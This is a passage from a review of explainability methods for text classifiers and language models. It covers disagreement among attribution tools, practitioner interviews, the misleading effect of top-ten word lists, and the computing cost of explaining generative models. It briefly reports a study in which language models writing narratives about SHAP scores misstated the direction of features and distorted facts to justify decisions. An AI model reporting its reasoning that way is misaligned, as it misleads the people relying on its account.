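Attribution methods also disagree about transformers, which have replaced LSTMs for most text tasks. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods on a transformer with about 400 million parameters that sorted medical abstracts into five categories. For each pair of methods, the team compared the top 20 tokens using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

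The average index was 0.27, at which two lists of equal length share about 43 percent of their tokens (2 × 0.27 / 1.27). SHAP and LIME agreed most, with an average of only 0.31. The methods did agree on some words. For example, all five picked "metastatic" in an abstract about melanoma.

These averages come from only five abstracts, one per category, which the team chose because they contained clear clinical terms. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods agree more on categories the model handles well. The lowest agreement, 0.17, was indeed in a catch-all category where the model recognized only 6 percent of abstracts. But one abstract per category is far too few to separate the effect of the category from the effect of the individual abstract.

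Measured agreement between methods depends heavily on how many top-ranked words a study compares. *PLEX* (2025) compares a new explanation method with LIME on emotion detection. The two methods ranked the same word first nearly 80 percent of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50 percent. The overlap then rose steadily as the lists grew longer, which the paper describes as a growing consensus. Some of that rise is inevitable, because two lists that contain every word of a text overlap completely.

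Averaging over many texts can also hide disagreement. *CALM* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME largely agreed on the most influential words when it averaged their scores over a test set. But suppose SHAP gives a word +0.3 in one review and −0.1 in another, while LIME gives it −0.1 and +0.3. Both averages are +0.1, even though the methods disagree about the sign in both reviews. The *CALM* result is reassuring for someone who wants to know which words a model generally relies on, but less so for someone who has to explain one decision.

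Methods can differ even in their overall rankings of features. On credit data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP.

There is less evidence on generative models. *DMDIntel* (2026) compared several methods on small versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and gives examples of negative sentences and hate speech. SHAP tended to list words such as "conference" and "scheduled" instead of "unable" and "shrieking". Integrated Gradients gave shorter lists that could leave out relevant words, such as "noise" and "constant". These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the methods disagree.

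The methods sometimes agree fairly well. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored a model's internal features instead of words, and found rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 among SHAP and two gradient-based methods.

Some of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* tested six methods on two transformers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT. In one experiment, the texts were random sequences of 20 periods and commas with random labels, so no position or symbol should have received the top score more often than any other. But on ModernBERT, the plain gradient gave its top score to the first position far too often, while Integrated Gradients gave its top score to periods more often than to commas. Both methods were applied to the same models, so the models alone cannot account for the difference.

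### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features. In 68 percent of the responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

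The team selected the examples, so that percentage does not show how often methods disagree. According to the main text, the team chose them to show various levels of agreement, but according to an appendix, it chose the case in which each pair of methods agreed most. If the appendix is right, participants found a lot of disagreement even in the examples where the methods agreed most.

When participants noticed any disagreement, the researchers asked which explanation they would rely on. In 38 percent of cases, they answered "it depends". Participants gave three common reasons for choosing one method over another. A third of all reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as better theory or a more recent paper. Another 32 percent were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

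None of these reasons shows that an explanation is right about a given prediction. One participant who relied on intuition acknowledged this, choosing Kernel SHAP because it "better aligns with my guess, which is not necessary true".

The researchers then asked about disagreement at work. Twenty participants had used explainability methods in their jobs, and 19 of them answered. Fourteen had met disagreement and five had not, though three of those five said they had not really paid attention to it. The 14 dealt with it in different ways:

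| Response to disagreement at work | People | Share of the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rules of thumb, such as using a favorite method or the best-documented software | 7 | 50% |
| No way to resolve it | 5 | 36% |
| A measure of quality, such as fidelity (another word for faithfulness) | 2 | 14% |

According to the 2024 journal version, 86 percent of the study's participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do when methods disagreed. But the figure applies only to the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreement at work. Twelve of them gave these answers, which is 48 percent of all 25 participants. The study is also only partly about text, since six of the 19 used explanations for text or language data.

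Krishna and colleagues did not ask people whether they were satisfied with their explanation methods, so the link between disagreement and dissatisfaction is an inference. It is most plausible for the five people who had no way to resolve disagreements, some of whom asked researchers for help. The seven with rules of thumb might be content, because a rule such as always choosing SHAP gives them an answer every time, though perhaps not a good one.

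### Why explanations are hard to check

When explanation methods disagree, nobody has a list of the language model's true reasons to check them against. Faithfulness measures are a substitute, and they can conflict but don't always. On transformer text classifiers, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that three measures broadly agreed, and that SHAP and a similar method did consistently well. Running several measures on one's own model is therefore worthwhile, because they may all favor the same method.

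Another approach is to compare explanations with human rationales, which are words that people have marked as the reasons for a label. *Learning to Explain* (2026) used annotated tokens to compare a new method with 13 existing ones, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A common score for such comparisons is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of highlighted words that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the words the annotator marked that the explanation highlights.

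This comparison measures plausibility, because it rewards an explanation for describing the annotator's reasoning instead of the model's. Suppose an annotator marks both words in "not good", as most people would, but the classifier responds only to "not". A faithful explanation would highlight only "not", with a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. An unfaithful explanation that highlights both words would get a perfect F1 of 1.

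Experiments also suggest that plausibility and faithfulness do not always improve together. *Explanation Bias is a Product* cites one study in which training a model on more data usually made explanations more plausible but not more faithful. In another, LIME's explanations were more faithful, but not more plausible, for larger versions of a model.

Human rationales also take a long time to collect. If a doctor needed two minutes to mark the important words in a medical abstract, marking the 5,000 abstracts that Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues sampled would take about 167 hours. A second doctor would have to mark at least some of the same abstracts to show whether doctors agree.

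A reliable explanation for one model may also be wrong for another. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different feature attributions. Attributions tended to agree between models of the same type, but agreed much less between different types, such as decision trees and linear models. A human rationale for a text stays the same whichever model a company uses, so it cannot faithfully explain them all.

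Practitioners also lack a standard test of explanation quality. Software packages such as Quantus and BEExAI offer ready-made measures, but Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues write that adoption is uneven and that most applied studies still look at the output of a single method. The team also found that standard explainability libraries did not fully support DeBERTa-v3, so it had to program three of its five methods itself. A company with a less common model might have to do the same before it could compare explanations.

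Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 44.1 percent of the users they surveyed did not know how to check an explanation's quality. This is less surprising given that explainability methods disagree and there is no agreed way to check them.

### Better benchmarks

Many of these problems would be smaller if researchers tested methods on shared tasks with known answers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) released a public dataset for evaluating attributions on language models, partly to give researchers a shared basis for comparison. The random punctuation test in *Explanation Bias is a Product* also has a known answer, which is that no symbol or position matters.

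Companies could also build small tests for their own classifiers. A developer could add a meaningless word to some training reviews, label those reviews negative, and confirm that the trained model classifies new reviews as negative when they contain the word. An explanation of these predictions should then highlight the word. Benchmarks are better at ruling out methods that fail such easy tests than at certifying the rest, which may still be wrong about subtler patterns, such as the interaction between "not" and "good".

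### Combining methods

Some researchers merge several explanations into one, most simply by averaging the scores, but the average may not be something anyone wants to know. For "not good", averaging occlusion and SHAP gives −0.625 for "not" and −0.125 for "good". Neither score matches the effect of deleting that word, and the two add up to −0.75, while the actual change from the empty text is −0.40.

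Another option is to trust whatever most methods highlight. *Explanation Bias is a Product* provides some support for this, because the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased. But *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* points out that when one method disagrees with the majority, that method, the majority or all of them could be unfaithful. Some methods, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, are also similar by design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

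A majority vote is therefore a reasonable way to spot an odd explanation that needs a closer look, but not a good reason to believe the most common one.

### Training models so that explanations agree

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model instead of the explanation methods. Developers would train it to make accurate predictions and also to produce similar scores under different methods. In general form, the training minimizes

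(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between explanations

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the importance of agreement. The paper describes this as making disagreement a controllable parameter, so that it no longer catches people off guard.

Changing a model so that explanation methods agree may make it less capable. One classifier described earlier has the same SHAP scores for "not good" as the original, but "not" always lowers its probability by 0.45 and "good" always raises it by 0.05. Occlusion and LIME therefore give the same scores as SHAP, whatever LIME's settings, and so does Integrated Gradients if the output changes evenly between the different versions of the text. Unlike the original, this classifier can't treat "good" as strongly positive alone and negative after "not".

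Real models need not become this simple, and a small loss of accuracy might be acceptable for a loan decision that someone has to justify. Language models could lose much more, because they are useful largely for their ability to respond to context. Simplifying a model is also impractical for companies that use one someone else trained.

### Choosing a method by the question

The most promising remedy is to decide what an explanation is for before choosing a method. One participant in the online study by Krishna and colleagues already did this, choosing based on whether the goal was to compare a case with a baseline or to understand the model's immediate local behavior.

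| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| What would happen if this word were missing? | Delete the word and run the model again |
| How does the model respond to small changes to this text? | LIME, with most of the weight on close copies |
| How much of the total change from a baseline should each word get? | SHAP or Integrated Gradients |
| What change would reverse the decision? | A counterfactual explanation |

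This approach makes many disagreements harmless, because answers to different questions need not match. Some disagreements remain, however, such as when SHAP and Integrated Gradients both divide up a total but divide it differently.

If two methods should agree and don't, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that they explain the same output and score the same units. One tool may explain a probability and the other its log-odds, or one may score words and the other pieces of words. The next step is to compare how the methods compute a feature's effect.

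A single method can also give different results when it is rerun on the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran Kernel SHAP five times on the same predictions for tabular data. In one setup, the usual top feature ranked first about 96 to 97 percent of the time on two datasets, but only 70 percent of the time on a third. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* therefore measures how much scores change between repeated runs before interpreting other differences. Practitioners could do the same by running each tool a few times with different random seeds.

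They should also choose the method before they see its results. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) generated 92,000 explanations and found that a malicious user with several to choose from could include or exclude particular features. A lender could similarly run several attribution methods on a rejected application and show the applicant the one that gave the least weight to age. Recording the question and the method in advance would make this harder and give the applicant a clearer idea of what the scores mean.

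## Explanations that their readers find hard to understand

Even when a practitioner has chosen a suitable method, its output is often hard to understand. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1 percent of users had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. How simple an explanation is depends on the reader. The experts interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues complained about explanations that made sense to them but not to colleagues or clients. Researchers can roughly measure simplicity by counting the words that are given scores, but a short list of scores in an unfamiliar unit may be harder to follow than a page of colored text.

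### Why word scores are hard to read

The most obvious problem is length. A one-page letter has about 400 tokens, so a complete explanation of one prediction has 400 scores. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment with 100 people in which larger explanations slowed readers down and made them less satisfied. According to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, which cites the same research, the larger explanations did not necessarily make readers less accurate, so a long explanation can annoy people even when they understand it.

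Language models split uncommon words into pieces, and attribution tools may score each piece separately. A tool might divide "notarized" into "not", "ari" and "zed" and highlight only "not", which a reader would take for a negation. Adding the pieces' scores usually gives a sensible score for the word, though with SHAP the sum may differ from the score the word would get as a single unit.

Readers need training to interpret the signs and scales of explanation scores. A positive score means that part of the input raised the output being explained, so when that output is the probability of fraud, a positive score counts against the claimant. Many tools give scores in log-odds, where a score of 1 corresponds to a rise in probability from 50 percent to 73 percent, but from 95 percent only to 98 percent. More than half of the data scientists surveyed by Kaur and colleagues did not understand the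 score axis at all, and clients are unlikely to do better.

Finally, scores for single words don't show how the words combine. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) includes a suspicious toy review whose writer says they bought the product for a daughter at Christmas and also for a son's birthday. No single word contains the contradiction. A tool could highlight "daughter" and "son", but the reader would have to work out why they matter.

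### What a ten-word summary leaves out

Showing only the highest scores makes an explanation quicker to read but less faithful. Suppose an insurer's classifier reads a 400-token claim letter and gives "fraud" a probability of 27 percent, which is −1.0 in log-odds. With no text at all, it would give 50 percent, or 0. In this invented example, the SHAP scores are:

| Number of tokens | Score of each | Combined score |
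|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.20 | +2.0 |
| 40 | −0.05 | −2.0 |
| 250 | −0.006 | −1.5 |
| 100 | +0.005 | +0.5 |

Ignoring signs, the scores add up to 6.0, and the ten highest hold 2.0, or a third of the total. A reader who adds up only the scores on display would reach very different conclusions depending on how many the tool shows:

| Tokens shown | Share of the total, ignoring signs | Sum of the scores shown | Probability of fraud this implies |
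|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | +2.0 | 88% |
| 50 | 67% | 0 | 50% |
| 400 | 100% | −1.0 | 27% |

The ten scores are all correct, but a claims handler who sees only those words would think the model had rated the claim as probably fraudulent, when it had rated it as probably legitimate.

Splitting words into pieces can make this worse. If the letter mentions an "electroencephalogram" and the model splits the word into five pieces that score −0.05 each, the word's total is −0.25. That total is larger in magnitude than any score in the top ten, but none of the pieces appears in the list.

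The top ten tokens would mislead readers much less if the other 390 mostly affected the output in the same direction. Readers can't know whether they do unless the tool shows it, so a good display would add a line such as "other 390 tokens: −3.0". This line would correct the total but wouldn't explain what made the letter look honest. The tool could instead score whole sentences. Twenty sentence scores are readable and can still add up to the full change in output, but they don't show which words mattered.

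A list of the highest-scoring features may also leave out what the reader needs. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. The head of a consulting firm said the strongest features were usually "rather banal things", and that more novel ones began to appear around fifth or sixth place. A data scientist in healthcare found that doctors had little use for a ranking of 200 features, or even for the top ten, because they wanted the five things they always look at. An explanation limited to those five would be simpler and more plausible, but less faithful if the model relies on something else.

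### Different readers want different explanations

Hong and colleagues sort the people around a model into three roles. Builders develop it, consumers use its output, and "breakers" test it against their knowledge of the field, the product or the law. Most of the interviewees were builders, and many worked out explanations with people in the other roles. One doctor who helped build hospital models described meeting colleagues about every three weeks to hear what was wrong with the latest version. Builders often found it hard to tell what the others did not know.

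This negotiation may start before the model exists. One data scientist in finance would first ask business staff which variables they expected to matter, so that the model's features would make sense to them later. Developers of language models can't do this as easily, because the features are whatever tokens the text contains. The study has little direct evidence on text. One interviewee listed sentiment analysis among their projects and a few worked on speech, but most of the others worked with data such as bank or patient records.

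The right explanation also depends on what readers already know. The doctor was at first reluctant to show explanations to people in healthcare, fearing they would mistake an influential feature for a cause. This worry faded because clinicians understand that a symptom such as a fast heart rate results from a disease, and that treating the symptom may not cure the disease. A general audience might read the same explanation less carefully.

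Interviews with fact-checkers provide better evidence on text, although fact-checkers use AI tools rather than build or run them. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals who dealt with written claims, images, audio and video. The fact-checkers wanted to know which sources a tool had consulted, how it had searched, and which passage or video frame supported its verdict, so that they could repeat the check themselves.

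Both bare numbers and full technical detail can be hard for fact-checkers to understand. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another had used a tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which they thought no journalist would understand.

The fact-checkers disagreed about how faithful an explanation has to be. Three wanted one that was easy to understand and pass on to their readers, even if it did not represent how the tool actually worked. Others thought an explanation that differed greatly from how the tool worked would be unreliable, and one worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Warren and colleagues conclude that developers should not shorten an explanation by cutting details needed for checking. This seems right for fact-checkers, who may find a longer explanation easier to follow if it uses familiar steps instead of an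 unfamiliar score.

Readers' needs may differ even within one company. Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon about AI that predicts product quality from sensor data (*Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, 2026). The two who monitored day-to-day production wanted to know what was wrong and where to look, while the two who developed new processes wanted to know how the system reasoned, how confident it was, and what would happen if they changed a setting.

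None of the four interviewees asked for attribution scores, which Mević and Krivić interpret as a mismatch between tools such as SHAP and what practitioners need. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because the interviews lasted about 15 minutes each, the engineers hardly used AI in their daily work, and the listed questions did not mention SHAP. Some interviewees may never have seen an attribution score. With only two people in each role, the differences between roles could be differences between individuals.

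### Readers who accept wrong explanations

An explanation that people find easy to read can still mislead them. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews, each with a sentiment model's prediction and some highlighted words. In five reviews, the highlighted words were the five that a simple gradient-based method ranked highest, and in the other five they were chosen at random from the remaining words. Participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly supported the prediction.

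On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the five real highlights (80 percent) and 2.59 of the five random ones (52 percent), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Rahimi and Jain suspect that random highlights were often accepted because people who see a prediction and some highlighted words invent a connection between them.

Participants may have had other reasons for agreeing. The researchers assumed that the predictions were correct because the model had been 95 percent accurate on test data. Someone who saw an obviously negative review labeled "negative" may have agreed with the label and paid little attention to the highlights. Random words can also be reasonable evidence, since a furious review has many angry words and some will be outside the top five. The study is still a useful warning that agreement with an explanation doesn't show that the reader has checked it.

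Explanations in ordinary language can be even more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions each, with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time, though participants did not know this. Half of the responses included an explanation, and half included links to sources.

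Here an "explanation" meant facts supporting the answer, such as population figures, not a description of how a model had reached it. The researchers produced explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Rating of the justification when right (1 to 7) | Rating of the justification when wrong (1 to 7) |
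|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. When Theta gave no sources, people rated explanations of wrong answers as highly as explanations of right ones. Explanations also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which Kim and colleagues treat as a partial sign of satisfaction. Even for wrong answers, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 65.3 to 27.6 percent.

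Greater reliance can still be worthwhile if the model is usually right. Without sources, explanations raised participants' accuracy by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, explanations would improve accuracy overall whenever the model was right more than about 29 percent of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but publishing one false verdict may harm a fact-checking organization more than several correct ones help it. The questions were also unusually hard, since fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered each one correctly without help.

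Sources were the better safeguard, reducing agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. Adding an explanation removed most of this benefit, perhaps because the response then seemed complete. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent). One such explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave figures that make it about half. Only three explanations were inconsistent, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. If the effect is real, language models' remaining mistakes could become harder to spot as their writing becomes more consistent.

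Neither experiment tested practitioners who use SHAP or LIME. Rahimi and Jain recruited through email lists and do not report their participants' expertise, while Kim and colleagues recruited members of the public. But both experiments used text, and their participants resemble the clients and other end users that practitioners have to explain their models to.

### Explanation by dialogue

Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed 26 experts, and 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation with an explanation system. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes and tests a conversational system built by some of the same researchers. A doctor can ask TalkToModel how important body mass index is for patients over 30, and then ask which features matter more "for these people".

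The system uses a language model to translate the question into a command, such as one that selects the patients over 30 and ranks their features. It runs the command on the model being explained and the data, then inserts the results into a prewritten template. The language model never writes the answer itself, so it can't make up a number.

Users don't have to choose an attribution method either. TalkToModel runs LIME with four different widths as well as Kernel SHAP, and picks the explanation with the highest faithfulness score:

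faithfulness = Σ average of | f(x) − f(x + noise on the top k features) |

Here f(x) is the model's output for the original input, and the sum runs over k from 1 to half the number of features. As with comprehensiveness, an explanation does better on this measure when its top features affect the output more. The automatic choice is convenient for users, but a different measure might lead to a different choice.

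Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard on a model that predicts diabetes. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, almost all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each person answered five questions with each system.

| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Machine learning group, dashboard | Machine learning group, TalkToModel |
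|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The last row is the product of the first two. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. More than 80 percent of each group found TalkToModel easier to use. Among healthcare workers, 73 percent would be more likely to use it, but only seven of the 13 in the machine learning group would. One of the 13 said they would "almost always rather look at the data myself" than get an answer within seconds.

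These are large improvements, but they mostly show that people found information faster and more reliably. A typical question was whether glucose was more important than age for the model's prediction about a patient. Participants could answer correctly by reading off the tool's output, even if that output was not faithful to the model. Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions whose answers took several steps to look up, so a better dashboard might have closed some of the gap.

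TalkToModel can also turn a question into the wrong command. On test questions about three datasets, its best language model produced exactly the right command only 64 to 77 percent of the time. In the user study, the system failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 messages. But a wrong command is more dangerous than an outright failure, since the user may get a clear and correct answer to the wrong question. Newer language models would probably make fewer of these errors.

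TalkToModel works only with tables, but a similar system for text could answer a question about one word by deleting that word and rerunning the classifier.

Explanations can improve people's understanding of an AI system without improving their decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people assessed loan applications in table form. Participants first judged each applicant without help. They then saw an AI system's advice, with explanations from either a dashboard or a conversational assistant, and could change their minds. The conversations led to limited improvements in understanding and trust. Users of both systems relied too much on the AI, and more so when a large language model powered the conversation. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something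 better than they do.

### Turning scores into prose

Another remedy is to have a language model describe the scores in plain words. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared three displays: a SHAP chart alone, the chart with generic text, and the chart with text adapted to the context. Laypeople felt they understood more with each addition. Experts could interpret SHAP directly, and the kind of text made only a marginal difference to them. Warren and colleagues cite a study of a disinformation detector in which written explanations helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists. Written explanations may therefore help practitioners' clients more than practitioners.

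The clearest evidence that people prefer written explanations to highlighted words comes from Naveed and colleagues. They interviewed ten people about how they recognize fake reviews and found cues such as excessive detail and a sales-like tone. They then put these cues into a language model's prompt and asked 166 people to compare the model's written explanations with highlighted words. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanations much better), the average ratings were +1.33 for satisfaction, +1.31 for understandability and +1.22 for trust.

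Participants' ratings of satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, so they probably reflect one overall impression. Participants rated prose very favorably, and their comments help explain why. One said of the highlighting, "I cannot understand what it means," though some found the prose too long or repetitive.

However, the experiment does not show that the written reasons matched how any model made its decisions. The main prompt told the language model to read the review, decide for itself whether it was real, and give humanlike reasons for its decision, but included no attribution scores. A second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess faithfulness. If a company replaced its SHAP plots with such text, its clients might be more satisfied but know less about its classifier.

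Giving the language model the real scores helps, but the model can still misreport them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested several language models that wrote narratives about SHAP scores for tabular data. They almost always stated the predicted probability correctly and got at least 90 percent of the feature values right. But the two small models got the direction of a feature's effect right in only 71 to 76 percent of cases. If errors were independent, a model that was right 75 percent of the time would get all three directions right in only 42 percent of narratives about three features. More expensive models did better. Mistral Large, for example, got 81 to 97 percent of directions right, depending on the dataset.

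Some of these errors made the narratives more believable. One model always named the applicant's checking account as the most important factor in a credit decision, whatever its SHAP rank, apparently because people would expect it to be. In a third of the cases about students' performance, the top three features all favored passing, but two models wrongly described favorable features as risks. The paper attributes this to language models sometimes distorting the facts to justify an unfavorable decision.

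The same thing could happen with the invented insurance letter, where the top ten words all point toward fraud but the model rates fraud as unlikely. A language model given only those words and the decision might describe some of the words as signs of honesty. This explanation would be easier to read than the scores, and a claims handler would have no reason to doubt it.

Software can catch this kind of error. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model writes the narrative, and another part of the system compares its claims with the SHAP table and sends back corrections. The checker eventually reports that the narrative is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". This check is sensible, but it covers only the four features with the largest scores. An accurate account of the four highest-scoring words in the insurance letter would pass, even though it would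 give the wrong impression of the decision. The check also can't detect SHAP scores that are unfaithful to the model.

Templates like those in TalkToModel are safer when an explanation has to support an important decision, because filling in a template can't reverse the sign of an attribution to make a better story. Several participants in the study by Naveed and colleagues suggested combining short written explanations with selective highlighting. For the insurance letter, the written part could be "The ten highlighted words raised the probability of fraud, but the other 390 tokens lowered it by more."

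## Large generative models: cost, poor fit and newer methods

Explaining a chatbot's answer takes far more computing than explaining a classifier's label, and it is less clear what to explain. The experts interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues complained about the amount of computing required, delays, and models too large for the usual methods. Since most of the uses they described were classification, generative models can account for only part of their dissatisfaction. Newer methods need much less computing or produce explanations that are easier to read, but there is little evidence on whether practitioners like them better.

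### Why tools for classifiers fit generators badly

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes text generation as a series of classifications, one for each token. SHAP or LIME can explain any single classification, but a 500-token answer would need 500 such explanations. With a 4,000-token prompt, these would contain 2 million scores for the prompt alone.

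One way to shorten this is to explain the whole answer at once. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the answer's total log-probability:

F = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the answer's token t, and the sum runs over all the answer's tokens. Suppose the model gives the tokens of a two-token answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so F is −0.92. If deleting a word from the prompt lowers the first probability to 0.2, F falls to −2.30, and the word's effect is 1.39.

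Each prompt word now has one score, but that score may not answer the user's question. An insurer's chatbot might write, "We have rejected your claim because the form arrived late. Please call us if you have questions." The customer wants to know about the rejection, but F also includes the second sentence. F depends on exact wording too, so it falls if an edit to the prompt makes the model prefer "declined" to "rejected", even though the decision is the same.

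A user can instead explain only the tokens that state the decision, or explain a contrast, such as log p("rejected") − log p("approved"). *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) lists several gradient-based methods that produce contrastive explanations. Someone still has to choose the contrast, and the explanation for "rejected" instead of "approved" may differ from the explanation for "rejected" instead of "postponed".

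Tools that measure a word's influence by deleting it can also underrate the prompt when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The meeting has moved to Friday", and the model repeats the day in its reasoning and answers "Friday". If a tool deletes "Friday" from the prompt but keeps the reasoning, the model can still copy the answer from the reasoning, so the tool gives the prompt almost no credit even though the information came from there.

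*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. As the written reasoning grew longer, its share of the total score rose from about 80 percent to over 90 percent. About 26 percent of the relevant prompt tokens were among the top-scoring tenth of the prompt when the model answered directly, but fewer than 10 percent were when it reasoned first. The scores may fairly describe what the model used at the last step, but they are little help to someone trying to find which part of a contract led to an answer.

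Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also blame the design of the methods. They write that most attribution techniques were made for encoder models, which read a text in both directions, and do not capture how decoder-only models such as chatbots generate text from left to right. This criticism is reasonable for methods that rely on a model's internal structure, but it applies less to SHAP and LIME, which ignore that structure and are limited mainly by the amount of computation they need.

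### What one explanation costs

Computing exact Shapley values for a 20-token input takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 model evaluations, one for each subset of the tokens. At a hundredth of a second each, that is almost three hours. A 4,000-token input would need 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ evaluations, a number with 1,205 digits.

Tools therefore use a sample. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 altered copies of a 4,000-token prompt, replacing words with a filler so that the length stays the same. The model then has to process 4 million tokens for one explanation. Prices vary a lot between models, but at an illustrative $5 per million input tokens, the explanation costs $20, whereas processing the original prompt once costs 2 cents.

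Even 1,000 copies may be too few. A linear model with a coefficient for each of 4,000 tokens has no unique best fit to 1,000 observations unless the tool restricts the model further, as LIME does by limiting the number of words. Fitting all the coefficients and the constant takes at least 4,001 copies, which cost about $80. Scoring larger units is much cheaper. If the prompt has 40 paragraphs, a tool can remove each one in turn and compare the results with the original for about 82 cents.

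The answer adds little computation if the tool can score a fixed answer, because a transformer can process the prompt and a finished answer together and return the probability of every answer token in one pass. A 500-token answer would raise the total from 4 million to 4.5 million tokens.

This shortcut works only if the company can get those probabilities. Many commercial interfaces return only text, and some give probabilities only for text the model has generated, not for an answer the user supplies. Without them, the company would have to generate a new answer for each altered prompt and measure how much it differs from the original. For 1,000 copies, that would add 500,000 output tokens, or $12.50 at an illustrative price of $25 per million. The results would also be noisier, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

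| What the company can obtain | What it can use |
|---|---|
| Generated text only | Self-explanations; comparing answers to edited prompts |
| Probabilities for a supplied answer | The above, plus LIME, SHAP and similar methods on a fixed answer |
| The model's weights (its internal numbers) | The above, plus gradient-based methods, methods that alter attention, and mechanistic interpretability |

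A method can be too slow even when its price is acceptable. If each pass takes half a second, 1,000 passes run one after another take more than eight minutes. Running many passes at once on more processors shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. Eight minutes may be fine for a complaint that an employee will review the next day, but not for a customer waiting for a chatbot to reply.

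Gradient-based methods need fewer passes through the model for a single output but more memory. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) note in *AtMan* that computing gradients takes almost twice the memory of an ordinary run, so a company may have to leave half of each processor's memory free or run a second copy of the model just for explanations. Explaining an answer token by token is also slow. Pan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours for a 5,000-token answer.

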